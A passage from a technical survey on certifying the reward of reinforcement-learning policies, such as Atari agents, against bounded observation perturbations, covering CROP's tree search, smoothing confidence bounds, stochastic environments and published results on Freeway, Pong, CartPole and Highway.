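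A valid version would continue from every position that the paddle could have reached. A flight of 30 steps with two possible moves per step gives 31 such positions. Even with memoisation, following the flight step by step would mean smoothing 465 states, which takes between 15 and 70 minutes. The bound is also looser at small ε, because the program includes positions that the attacker may be unable to bring about.

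The other suggestion is to run attacks first and use their results for pruning. The total reward under an attack of size 0.2 is an upper bound on the value that the search will find at ε = 0.2, because the attacked game is in the tree. A low total lets the program prune heavily from the beginning. In a game without negative rewards, if an attack brings the total reward down to zero, the value is zero at that size and all larger ones, so the search can stop before reaching that size.

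The program must not use this total too early. Suppose that the undisturbed game earns 5 and an attack of size ε = 0.2 reduces this to 2. An attack of size ε = 0.1 leads to a different game, which has earned 2 by its halfway point and earns 4 in total. If the program already uses m = 2 at ε = 0.1, it abandons this game halfway, finds nothing else below 5 and reports a bound of 5 instead of the correct value, 4.

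One remedy is to report 2 as the bound for ε = 0.1, which is valid but lower than necessary. It is better to compute the action radii along the attacked game. The game enters the tree at the largest of these radii, which is at most 0.2, and the program can use the game's total from that size onwards.

### An exhaustive search and its shortcut

Before CROP, Oikarinen and colleagues wrote an exhaustive search called Absolute Worst-Case Reward. It builds the whole tree for one fixed ε, using bounds on the Q-values to determine the sets of possible actions.

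The method runs a new search for each ε and treats every path separately, because it has no queue of critical sizes, no pruning and no memoisation. Freeway has three actions, so there can be up to 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, paths over 80 steps. That is why Oikarinen and colleagues stopped after 80 of the roughly 2,000 steps in a full game.

For longer games they used the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, the single-path shortcut that produced the pessimistic reward for RoadRunner. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the game.

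A test of the shortcut compared the two methods on 20 Freeway episodes at each of several perturbation sizes, recording whether the policy still scored a point within 80 steps. The methods agreed on every episode at three of the sizes, and on 37 of the 40 episodes across two others.

In all three disagreements, the greedy value must have been too high, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certificate. The greedy path is one of the paths in the exhaustive search, so its total can never be lower than the exhaustive minimum. In those three episodes, the policy scored on the greedy path but not on at least one other path.

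The greedy value can also be too low, because its path may include actions that no attacker can cause. The policy's true worst-case reward may therefore be higher or lower than the greedy value.

The methods agreed in 97 of 100 episodes, which is good for a method that takes so little computation, but the test was easy. A good policy scores on Freeway about once every 60 steps, so the methods had to agree on little more than whether a single point was scored. They also agree almost automatically when ε is so small that few actions can change, or so large that most paths fail. Over a full game, an early change has many more chances to do damage that the Q-values do not reflect.

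The greedy path is part of the tree, so a complete search could follow it first and use its total for pruning without weakening the guarantee.

### Newer ways to shrink the tree

Tighter bounds at each state would reduce the number of branches. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a form of branch and bound that splits the region around an observation instead of the network's undecided units. If this removed two of ten early branching steps, the tree would be about four times smaller, so the program could spend up to four times as long on each state without increasing the total running time.

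Marzari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN scaled well as the number of checks grew, and that methods based on bound propagation came to outperform exact solvers. But they compared the methods only on fully connected networks for small tasks such as CartPole and aircraft collision avoidance. Atari policies take images as input and have far more units, so similar gains there are uncertain.

The survey also covers methods that work backwards from an action to the set of all observations that lead to it. With a set for each action, a program could find the possible actions at any state by checking which sets come within ε of the observation, instead of analysing the network again. On one collision-avoidance task, an exact calculation took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods found about 90% of the set in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds. A reward certificate cannot rely on these approximations,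 because an attacker could exploit the observations they miss. It needs an approximation that contains the whole set, even if it also includes extra observations, and Marzari and colleagues report that methods of that type still scale poorly to large policies.

*State abstraction* goes further and merges states that are not identical. The program might group all Pong states in which the ball is moving right and is above the paddle. To keep the reward bound valid, it must allow every action possible in any state of the group, follow every transition those states could make, and count the lowest reward. This can only lower the bound. If a bad path exists only because the group is too coarse, the program splits the group and tries again, a procedure called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. *VESPA* (2026), a paper on adapting policies safely, cites several verifiers that use this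 procedure or related abstractions for neural networks and decision trees.

A playable game is enough for CROP-LoRe, but abstraction also requires a description of how whole groups of states behave, which is difficult to write for a game observed through images. Approximation errors also accumulate over time. Marzari and colleagues name the growth of the state space as the main obstacle to verification over many steps, and note that such verification has no standard benchmarks.

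A simpler improvement would make unfinished searches useful. If a search stops partway through a round, the lowest total found so far is not a valid bound, because an unexplored path might have a lower one. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) addresses a similar problem in planning with uncertain transition probabilities. Its algorithm keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits on each action's value, drops branches that can no longer affect the decision, and can stop at any time with valid limits.

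The lower limit is easy to adapt to reward certificates. At any point in the search, the bound at the current ε is at least the smaller of the lowest finished total and the lowest value of R + L(s, t) among the possible branches not yet followed. Suppose a search in a game without negative rewards runs out of time at ε = 0.1, when the lowest finished total is 3 and the reward collected so far on every open branch is at least 1. The program can still certify a reward of 1.

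## What must be true for the reward bound to hold?

The reward bound depends on two assumptions. Each possible-action set must include every action that an attacker can cause, and the same action in the same state must always have the same result. With smoothing, the first assumption holds only with some probability, because the program estimates every average from a sample. The second holds in some simulators but few real environments.

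### The chance of an error somewhere in the search

Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of sampling error at each state (α = 0.05). One wrong radius can hide the worst game from the search, so the errors at different states add up. They give the confidence in the whole certificate as

$$(1-\alpha)^N,$$

where N is the number of explored states in which an attack is possible. They add that N is typically small, because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps. But their own threat model lets the attacker perturb every step, so N includes every state in the search.

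| N | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

A 200-step game has 200 states even without an attacker. Wu and colleagues exclude states where no attack happens, arguing that the certificate holds there automatically. But even in those states, an unlucky sample can make the program pick the wrong action as best and omit the one the policy takes.

The proof guarantees only these percentages. The true chance that the bound is right is probably much higher, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and many wrong radii don't make the bound wrong. But people use a certificate for its guarantee, and a guaranteed confidence of 0.6% is almost useless.

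### Dividing the allowed error

The fix is to allow a 5% chance of error for the whole search and divide it equally among the states. With 100,000 states, the allowed chance of error is 0.00005% per state. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

This costs surprisingly little, because the sampling margin grows only with the square root of ln(1/α):

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2{,}000{,}000}{\ln 20}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{14.5}{3.0}}\approx 2.2.$$

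In the earlier example, with smoothed values of 8, 6 and 3, a range from 0 to 10 and σ = 0.5, the margin grows from 0.122 to 0.269. The first radius falls from 0.128 to 0.106 and the second from 0.322 to 0.299. Keeping the old margin would take about 48,000 samples per state instead of 10,000. Each action in a state needs its own bound, but dividing the allowance among three bounds per state raises the margin's growth factor only from 2.2 to 2.3.

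Near-ties may be the larger problem. The gap below which an alternative action gets a radius of zero rises from 2.4% to 5.4% of the range. Actions in Pong often have similar values, so the search might have to branch at many more states, even at ε = 0.

Nobody knows in advance how many states a search will visit. Running the search first and then dividing by the number of states visited is circular, because wider margins make more actions possible, which adds states. There are two ways round this:

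- **Set a cap.** The program divides the 5% by a maximum number of states and stops if it reaches that number. A generous cap is cheap: allowing ten million states instead of 100,000 raises the factor from 2.2 to 2.5.
- **Use shrinking shares.** The i-th new state gets a share of α/(i(i + 1)). These shares never add up to more than α, however long the search runs. The margin is 1.1 times the original at the first state, 2.1 times at the 200th and 2.9 times at the 100,000th.

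In a deterministic game, the bound for a given ε requires dividing the 5% among only the 200 states of one game, so the margin grows by a factor of only 1.7. That game is one with the lowest reward an attacker can cause, and it does not depend on the program's samples. If the radii are right at each of its states, the search includes it, so the bound cannot be too high, whatever errors occur elsewhere. Covering every ε at once requires a share for each state of the worst game at each level of reward. If the reward can take only four values, the 5% is divided among 800 states and the margin grows by a factor of 1.8.

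Some work on teams of agents instead limits the expected share of wrong certificates. That is too weak here, because a single wrong radius in the worst game can invalidate the reward bound.

### Fresh samples during play

The policy can also make sampling errors while it plays, because it draws new samples at every step. The chances of these errors also add up over 200 steps.

A stricter radius can allow for them. Let d be the sampling margin during play, as a share of the range of Q-values. New samples within this margin cannot reverse the order of two actions whose exact averages differ by more than 2d. By the lemma behind the original radius, a perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's rescaled average q₁ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − ε/σ), and can raise the alternative's average in the same way. The stricter radius is therefore the ε that solves

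$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)=2d.$$

Setting d = 0 gives the original formula. Splitting a second 5% allowance across 200 steps and three actions gives d = 0.022.

| Errors allowed for | Radius of staying put | Radius of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| One state, 5% per bound | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| 100,000 states | 0.106 | 0.299 |
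| 100,000 states and 200 steps of play | 0.075 | 0.272 |

The second allowance applies to each game separately because the sampling during play can fail in any game, whereas a certificate is either right or wrong from the start.

Reusing one fixed set of noise at every step would make the policy repeatable, but the reward bound could still fail, because an attacker who knew the set could look for a perturbation at which that sample is misleading. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this problem because its certificate covers the average reward of the exact policy that is run, which adds a single random noise sample to each observation.

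### One simulator and one starting state

For their Atari experiments, Wu and colleagues chose a version of the games in which the random seed, set at the start, determines every chance event, so the same actions always produce the same game for a given seed.

The search also has to return to earlier positions. If a simulator cannot save positions, the program can restart with the same seed and replay the actions. This takes at most 200 game steps, which add little time to the seconds spent on smoothing. Neither method works on a physical robot, so its certificate would cover a simulation of the robot and would guarantee nothing where the simulation is wrong.

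The bound also covers only the starting state at the root of the tree, which Wu and colleagues describe as a potential pitfall in reading their results. Each new starting state needs its own search, but an operator could test a random sample of them. If the searches from 59 random starting states all return a bound of at least 2, then with 95% confidence, searches from at least 95% of all starting states would do the same. At three hours to four and a half days per search, the 59 searches would take between a week and nine months on one machine.

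A fixed start in a deterministic game also makes robustness too easy to achieve. Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Its radii would all be infinite and its reward bound perfect, but it would be useless with another seed. They therefore use a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. Wu and colleagues use a version without these random repeats, so their certificates do not measure how well a policy performs when the game unfolds differently.

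### Random environments

If an action can have several results, the program could add a branch for each one and take the lowest total as before. This bound would be valid but would assume the worst luck at every step as well as the worst attack. Bounding the average reward is usually more useful. The attacker then picks the worst possible action at each step, and the program averages over the results of that action.

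Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Starting from V_H(s) = 0 at the horizon, the program works backwards:

$$V_t(s)=\min_{a\in\Gamma_\varepsilon(s)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

V₀ at the starting state is a lower bound on the average total reward under any attack of size ε. To see why, suppose V_{t+1} is a valid bound at every state one step later. At step t the attacked policy takes some action in Γ_ε(s), so its average reward from then on is at least the value in brackets for that action, which is at least the minimum over Γ_ε(s). If the attacker acts at random or reacts to earlier events, the average reward is a weighted average of such values, so it can't be below the smallest of them.

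In the two-move game, suppose the first move goes wrong 10% of the time. Choosing A then leads to the state after B, and choosing B leads to the state after A. The total rewards are 5 for A and 1 for B in the state after A, and 4 for A and 2 for B in the state after B. At ε = 0.20, only A is possible in the state after A, so that state is worth 5. Both moves are possible in the state after B, so that state is worth the smaller reward, 2. Choosing A at the start gives an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, and choosing B gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Both are possible, so the bound is the smaller average, 2.3.

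| Perturbation size | Bound on the average reward | Bound with the worst luck |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 4.9 | 4 |
| From 0.05 up to 0.10 | 4.7 | 2 |
| From 0.10 up to 0.30 | 2.3 | 2 |
| From 0.30 | 1.1 | 1 |

The size 0.05 is now critical, although it was not in the deterministic game, because the game sometimes reaches the state after B by chance.

The search also has to change. CROP-LoRe's pruning rule no longer works, because a high-scoring branch still contributes to the average. The program has to store a value for each state and, whenever a new action becomes possible in a state, update the values of all states that can lead to it. The shortcut of counting sampling errors along a single worst game also fails, because the worst attack now passes through many states.

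The bound on average reward also requires that the attacker cannot predict chance events. An attacker who knew the random seed could use it to plan the attack, and then only the bound computed for the worst possible luck would hold.

### The attacker's decision problem

The recursion is a version of a result by Zhang and colleagues. Their setting, a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, is an ordinary decision process plus a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the policy in state s. They prove that finding the best attack on a fixed policy means solving another ordinary decision process. In that process, the attacker makes the decisions, its actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.

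Standard theory then guarantees that a best attack exists and needs no randomness. The policy's value under this attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues also prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the correct values from any starting guess.

For images, B(s) contains too many observations to try one by one. But a greedy policy takes one action for each observation, so the minimum over observations equals the minimum over the actions those observations can trigger. The radii give a short list that contains all of these actions, so the minimum over that list is still a lower bound.

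Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker without memory and leave other attackers to future work. If the policy is fixed and also has no memory, the reward bound holds without this assumption, because the backward argument above covers attackers who remember the whole game.

Memory matters for finding a good policy. In a three-state toy environment from Zhang and colleagues, the random policy has a value of 50 from every state, while a policy that always takes the first action has a value of 100 from two states but 0 from the third. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy is best from all three. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) therefore lets both the agent and the adversary use the game's history, and gives the first algorithm for computing an approximate equilibrium.

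Zhang and colleagues give a bound that avoids listing the states, but it is too loose to help here. It limits the loss from an attack to a constant multiplied by the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802 and the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 0.005. A greedy policy's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so if an attack can change even one action, the largest change is 1 and the bound exceeds any possible loss.

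Another option is to train a neural network as the attacker, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). This works on large problems but, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on the worst-case reward.

### Why the state space must be small

Even without an attacker, chance multiplies the number of paths, so the program has to merge paths that meet. With 10,000 distinct states, the recursion needs only two million values. Smoothing each state once would take 6 to 25 hours.

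An Atari game has far too many states to list. The recursion also needs the transition probabilities, but a simulator only produces sample transitions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, 2026) divides the state space into regions and uses data to compute a range for each probability, with a guaranteed confidence. It assumes that the coordinates of the next state vary independently and that the user knows how sharply the dynamics can change. A reward certificate could use the worst probabilities in each range.

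Nazeri's method needs up to 23 times less memory than an earlier one, but the largest problem it was tested on is a robot with four state variables. Dividing each variable into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million regions for four variables and more than 300 million for five.

When a small model is available, a *probabilistic model checker* such as Storm or PRISM can do the calculation. It computes the exact probability of an event in a model with known transition probabilities. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that running a fixed policy without an attacker leaves no choices in the model. With an attacker, a choice remains wherever more than one action is possible.

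*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a standard model-checker output, the lowest probability of satisfying a safety condition within h steps over all ways of choosing actions. If the model offers only the actions in Γ_ε(s) at each state s, this probability is a certificate against observation attacks.

Researchers have already combined adversarial attacks with model checking. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses properties such as the probability of a collision within 100 steps to study attacks on observations. The *COOL-MC* study of blood platelets mentions that the tool can check policies under observation attacks but doesn't use this feature. In a *COOL-MC* study of bridge maintenance, the tool calculated a failure probability of 3.55% for a trained policy without an attacker.

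That figure is exact for the model, which may be much simpler than the environment the policy was trained in. The original *COOL-MC* paper assumes no formal relation between the two. The bridge study reasonably recommends small models for finding faults in policies trained on large environments, but a guarantee would also require proof that the model never makes the policy look safer than it is.

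*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to a reward certificate for random environments. It models a sensor that returns each of a finite set of readings with a known probability, and an attacker who can shift each probability by up to δ. Its algorithm uses bisection to find the largest δ at which the policy's average reward stays above a chosen threshold, and it handles problems with tens of thousands of states.

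Their δ measures a change in probability, not the size of a perturbation as ε does. The attacker also cannot produce a reading that would never occur normally. A norm-bounded attack on an image does produce such readings, so the results do not carry over directly.

Kraske and colleagues also compare an attacker who must choose one set of shifted probabilities for the whole game with one who can change them in response to earlier events. In one example, a rover checks the size and texture of sand before entering a corridor. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones. If the grains are actually large and angular, the corridor is impassable, and a false reading of "smooth" traps a rover that has read the size correctly. If the rover has misread the size as small, the same false reading sends it on a safe detour. The attacker who can change the probabilities therefore falsifies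 the texture only when the rover has read the size correctly.

The flexible attacker is more dangerous but easier to analyse. A lower bound on reward under the flexible attacker takes polynomial time to compute and also holds for the fixed attacker, whose own bound can take exponential time. CROP-LoRe simplifies its analysis in the same way, by assuming a flexible attacker even when one patterned film covers the camera.

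### Policies that remember earlier observations

When a policy takes the last few frames together as input, one altered frame can affect several decisions, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

A certificate has to state whether ε limits the change to each frame or to the whole stack of frames. If the attacker can change each frame by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, the total change to a stack of four frames can reach √(4ε²) = 2ε, so a search that allows a total change of only ε might miss some attacks. The reward bound for a perturbation of 0.1 per frame is therefore the value of the staircase at 0.2. The ℓ∞ norm needs no adjustment, because the largest change to any pixel in the stack is still ε.

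The adjusted bound may still be lower than necessary. An exact search would have to treat the alterations still in the stack as part of the state, but these alterations can take a continuous range of values, so the program could not list them.

Using more frames may also make a policy easier to attack. Kumar and colleagues found that a CartPole policy using five frames was much more vulnerable than one using a single frame. They suggest that the cause is the larger number of inputs, 20 instead of 4. Each alteration also lasts for five decisions, which may contribute as well.

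The reward bound is harder to guarantee for recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. A perturbation can affect this memory for the rest of the game, so no fixed multiple of ε bounds its effect. If the program computes the radii with the memory contents from an undisturbed game, it may leave out actions that an attacker can cause, and the reward bound may be too high. A valid calculation has to start from every memory state that earlier attacks could have produced, and this range usually widens at each step. Kraske and colleagues avoid the problem by studying policies with a finite number of memory states. They prove that tracking pairs of an environment state and a memory state is enough, without the full history.

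### Continuous actions and large action sets

If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or an acceleration, almost any perturbation changes it slightly, so the certified radius for keeping exactly the same action is usually zero. Kumar and colleagues note that certificates for individual actions cannot be applied to such tasks. They give the example of Mountain Car, in which the policy controls a car's acceleration and only the total reward can be certified.

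A program could follow the whole range of actions by computing all the states that might result, but it would need a description of the dynamics, and small differences between states can grow quickly. If each step increased them by 5%, they would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps.

Rounding the policy's output to a finite set of actions makes the tree search possible again, as long as the policy also rounds its actions when deployed. But neighbouring steering angles tend to have similar Q-values, so perturbations of similar size can make the policy choose them. The search may then have to follow many angles at every step.

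Large action sets are less of a problem for the recursion over a small set of states. Each extra action adds one more average to compare when taking the minimum at each state, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

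## What have the certificates shown, and how do they compare with bounds on whole episodes?

In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested CROP's certificates on policies from nine methods. On Freeway, the best policies kept most of their guaranteed reward under fairly large perturbations, but on Pong the guaranteed reward fell to zero under very small ones. Other certification methods bound the reward of a whole episode without following individual actions. They give much weaker guarantees against an attacker who can perturb every step, but they work with random environments and continuous actions, which CROP's search cannot handle.

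### Nine policies in four games

Three of the nine policies matter most for the results. One was trained with RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. The other two were trained with different versions of SA-DQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues. One version searches for harmful perturbations with PGD, and the other uses certified bounds. All three were trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1/255, but CROP measures their robustness in the ℓ2 norm.

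The remaining six are an ordinary DQN, three policies trained with noise or attacks, one policy with random noise in its weights, and CARRL, which picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. Wu and colleagues ran all nine on CartPole and Highway and report Atari results for six of the nine.

| | Freeway and Pong | CartPole | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Colour image | 4 numbers | 25 numbers describing nearby cars |
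| Noise levels σ | 0.001 to 4 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.005 to 1 |
| Steps for radii and whole-episode bounds | 500 | 200 | 30 |
| Steps for the search | 200 | 10 | 10 |

The program averaged Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of each state. Wu and colleagues' paper gives 10 steps for the Highway search. The captions on their online leaderboard give 30, which is less believable because 30 steps with five actions allow about 10²¹ paths.

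Ten steps is a very short test in CartPole. Even a policy that always pushes the cart in the same direction usually keeps the pole up for eight to ten steps, so the certified reward can hardly drop below 8 out of 10, however strong the attacker is.

### How large the radii were

On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level up to σ = 1, where they reached about 1.6. Above σ = 1, its radii shrank slightly, while those of both SA-DQN policies kept growing and exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4. The ordinary DQN and the two policies trained on noisy or attacked images had small radii at every noise level.

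On an 84 by 84 pixel greyscale image, a radius of 1.6 covers a change of almost 5/255 to every pixel. On the full colour frame, which has about 14 times as many values, the same radius covers a change of 1.3/255 to each value. An attacker who concentrated the change on a few greyscale pixels could turn at most two from black to white within that radius.

RADIAL and SA-DQN reached their large radii in different ways. Under the formula, a radius of 1.6 at σ = 1 requires the values of the two best actions to differ by more than 80% of the estimated range. A radius of 2.0 at σ = 4 requires a difference of at most 38%, because most of that radius comes from the factor σ.

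A gap of 80% is surprising, since a single wrong step on Freeway usually delays the chicken only slightly. RADIAL's training penalises overlapping bounds, which may have exaggerated the differences between actions. The estimated range may also have been too narrow, so that clipping pushed the Q-values to its two ends. In both cases the radius is valid for the clipped policy, but it is a poor guide to how much the choice of action matters in the game.

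In Pong, the SA-DQN policy trained with certified bounds had the largest radii. For every policy, the radius rose as the ball approached the paddle and fell after the point. In the run Wu and colleagues illustrate, each cycle lasted about 80 steps. They attribute the rise to the Q-values, because the best action is worth much more than the others when the next few moves decide the point.

### Reward bounds on Freeway

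A good policy scores about once every 60 steps on Freeway, so a 200-step game is worth about 3 points. Wu and colleagues give these reward bounds from the search:

| Policy | Perturbation size ε | Noise level σ | Guaranteed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN with certified bounds | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| SA-DQN with certified bounds | 0.001 | Large | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
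| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The RADIAL result at ε = 1.2 is the most impressive. The policy provably scores at least 2 of its roughly 3 points even when an attacker can change every frame by up to 1.2.

More noise generally helps against large perturbations because it raises the limit on the radius, which is about 2.25σ with 10,000 samples. Once ε exceeds that limit, the search can't rule out any action at any state, so the bound drops to the worst score that any sequence of moves could produce. At σ = 0.005 this happens by ε = 0.011, so the guarantee of 3 points in the top row covers only tiny perturbations.

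Too much noise weakens the guarantee against small perturbations. The guarantee for SA-DQN fell from 3 points to 1 at ε = 0.001, although the smoothed policy played just as well without an attacker. The likely cause is near-ties between actions, which make the search follow several actions even at ε = 0.

On Freeway, the other policies ranked in this order: RADIAL, SA-DQN with certified bounds, SA-DQN with PGD, the policy trained on attacked images, and the policy trained on noisy images.

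### Why the bounds in Pong were so low

In Pong, the search returned non-zero bounds only for small σ and a narrow range of ε. Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is more stable than Pong, but the limit of 2.25σ on ε explains part of the difference. Most Pong policies tolerate noise only up to σ = 0.03, so their bounds must reach zero by ε = 0.07. A perturbation of that size can change about 300 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image by one brightness step each.

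The short horizon also makes the Pong results coarse. In the run with the 80-step cycles, the policy had won only two points by step 320. At that rate, it wins at most one or two points in a 200-step game, so the bound can drop directly from its full value to zero.

The small radii between rallies may lower the bounds further, because the search must include games in which the paddle drifts out of position before the ball returns.

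These bounds count only points won, because Wu and colleagues removed the penalty for "losing one ball". A Pong policy that wins one point and concedes five has a reward of 1 under this scoring. Wu and colleagues say they made the change for Freeway, but Freeway never deducts points, so the change would have had no effect there.

### CartPole and Highway

With little noise, the nine policies had almost the same certificates in CartPole. CARRL did better than the others as σ grew, although RADIAL sometimes had higher reward bounds. In Highway, CARRL did best at small σ, and RADIAL had the highest reward bounds at large σ.

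CARRL's good results make sense because its bounds are much tighter when the input is a handful of numbers than when it is an image. Policies trained in the ordinary way also coped well with noise in CartPole, but not in Freeway. The ranking of training methods therefore depends heavily on the game, and a policy's certificate on one game is a poor guide to its robustness on another.

### What attacks say about the bounds

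To test how tight the bounds were, Wu and colleagues attacked each smoothed policy with ten steps of PGD. They ran the attack once per setting, from the same starting state as the search. The reward under attack was never below the bound, and it equalled the bound over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

The true worst-case reward lies between the certificate and the reward under any attack, so the bound is exact where the certificate equals the reward under PGD. This holds even though PGD is a fairly weak attack, because a weak attack can only make a bound look looser than it is. A match at zero means less, since the reward cannot go any lower.

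When there is a gap, the experiment cannot show whether the attack is too weak or the bound too low. In Highway, Wu and colleagues found sizeable gaps for RADIAL and CARRL at large σ and suggested both explanations. They discuss attacks that learn to minimise the total reward, whereas PGD is designed only to change the action at each step. Oikarinen and colleagues also consider this a weakness of PGD, because a changed action is not necessarily worse.

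An attacker can probably do more damage to a smoothed policy than standard PGD does. Sun and colleagues published a noise-aware attack in 2024 that was more effective against smoothed policies than existing attacks. Wang and colleagues attacked their own policies in 2025 with PGD and AutoPGD, a stronger variant that spread its perturbations over more steps. The average rewards stayed above the certified ones.

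That last result does not prove that the certificates are loose. Wang and colleagues point out that their attacks begin using a fixed budget at the start of the game instead of saving it for the moments that matter most.

### Do stable actions predict reward?

The share of certified actions is much quicker to compute than a reward bound, so it would be useful if it predicted the reward. Oikarinen and colleagues report both this share and the greedy worst-case reward, the single-path estimate that takes the lowest-valued possible action at each step. Some of their policies were trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities directly instead of Q-values. The table gives results for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/255.

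| Game | Policy | Actions certified | Clean reward | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL (DQN) | 99.8% | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL (DQN) | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL (A3C) | 75.5% | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL (A3C) | 71.8% | 1,037 | 852 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL (DQN) | 99.4% | 44,495 | 45,770 |
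| RoadRunner | RADIAL (A3C) | 92.3% | 34,825 | 31,885 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 45,870 | 0 |

Every policy with at least 89% of its actions certified kept more than 90% of its clean reward. The ordinary DQNs, which had no certified actions, got the lowest possible score in all four games.

At intermediate values, the share of actions certified predicts very little about how much reward a policy keeps. Of three policies with 60% to 76% of their actions certified, one kept all of its reward, another kept 82% and the third kept none. The result depends on which actions are uncertified and whether the policy can recover from a mistake. In Pong, a quarter of the policy's actions can apparently change without it losing a point.

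The zero for SA-DQN on RoadRunner is only an estimate, and PGD at 1/255 hardly affected this policy. But the zero was a useful warning, because the policy's reward fell to 3,350 at 5/255, while RADIAL's DQN still earned 23,820.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the greedy reward is the better indicator of robustness. They cite Freeway and Pong, but these games are weak evidence for the claim, and RoadRunner supports it much better. On Freeway, RADIAL's higher greedy reward reflects its higher clean reward, and on Pong all three greedy rewards are the same.

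For RADIAL's DQN on RoadRunner, the greedy reward is higher than the clean reward. The difference is within statistical error, but it confirms that the greedy reward is not a guarantee.

### Smoothing the whole episode

Wu and colleagues also developed CROP-GRe, a method that avoids the search. Its policy adds one random noise sample to each observation and acts on the result. The method runs this policy for 10,000 games with no attacker and records the total reward of each.

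The idea is to treat the whole game as a single function. Its input is the list of all H perturbations joined into one long vector, and its output is the total reward. If each perturbation has length at most ε, the joined vector has length at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\dots+\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt H.$$

The method then applies the mathematics of smoothing to this long vector. For the average reward, it gives the bound

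$$J_E=\bar J-\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\varepsilon\sqrt H,$$

where J̄ is the average without an attacker and J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. Over 500 steps, the term being subtracted exceeds the full range of rewards once ε reaches 0.056σ. From that point the bound guarantees nothing, even for a perfect policy. Wu and colleagues themselves consider it too loose to be useful.

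Their other bound, for percentiles, is much better. The p-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attacker, where

$$p'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0. The program sorts the 10,000 recorded rewards and takes a value slightly below the p′-th percentile to allow for sampling error. With H = 500, the formula gives the following levels.

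| Perturbation size | Percentile that bounds the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50th |
| 0.05σ | 13th |
| 0.10σ | 1.3rd |
| 0.15σ | 0.04th |

At 0.15σ, only about 4 of the 10,000 recorded games lie below the required level, and the program has to use the very worst game as its bound. Soon afterwards even the worst game is not low enough. To be 95% sure that at least one recorded game lies below the p′-th percentile, the program needs

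$$(1-p')^{10{,}000}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p'\ge 0.0003.$$

Since Φ⁻¹(0.0003) is about −3.43, the largest perturbation size that the method can certify is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{3.43\,\sigma}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.15\,\sigma.$$

Playing a million games instead of 10,000 would raise this limit only to 0.20σ. With 10,000 games and σ = 0.03, about the most that Pong policies tolerate, the limit is 0.005.

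The search gives guarantees at much larger perturbations than the median bound does. With σ = 0.75, it guaranteed RADIAL 2 points on Freeway at ε = 1.2, which is 1.6σ. Over the same 200 steps, the median bound gives no guarantee beyond 0.24σ. The median bound is also a weaker guarantee, because up to half of the games may score below it.

### Attackers who react to the game

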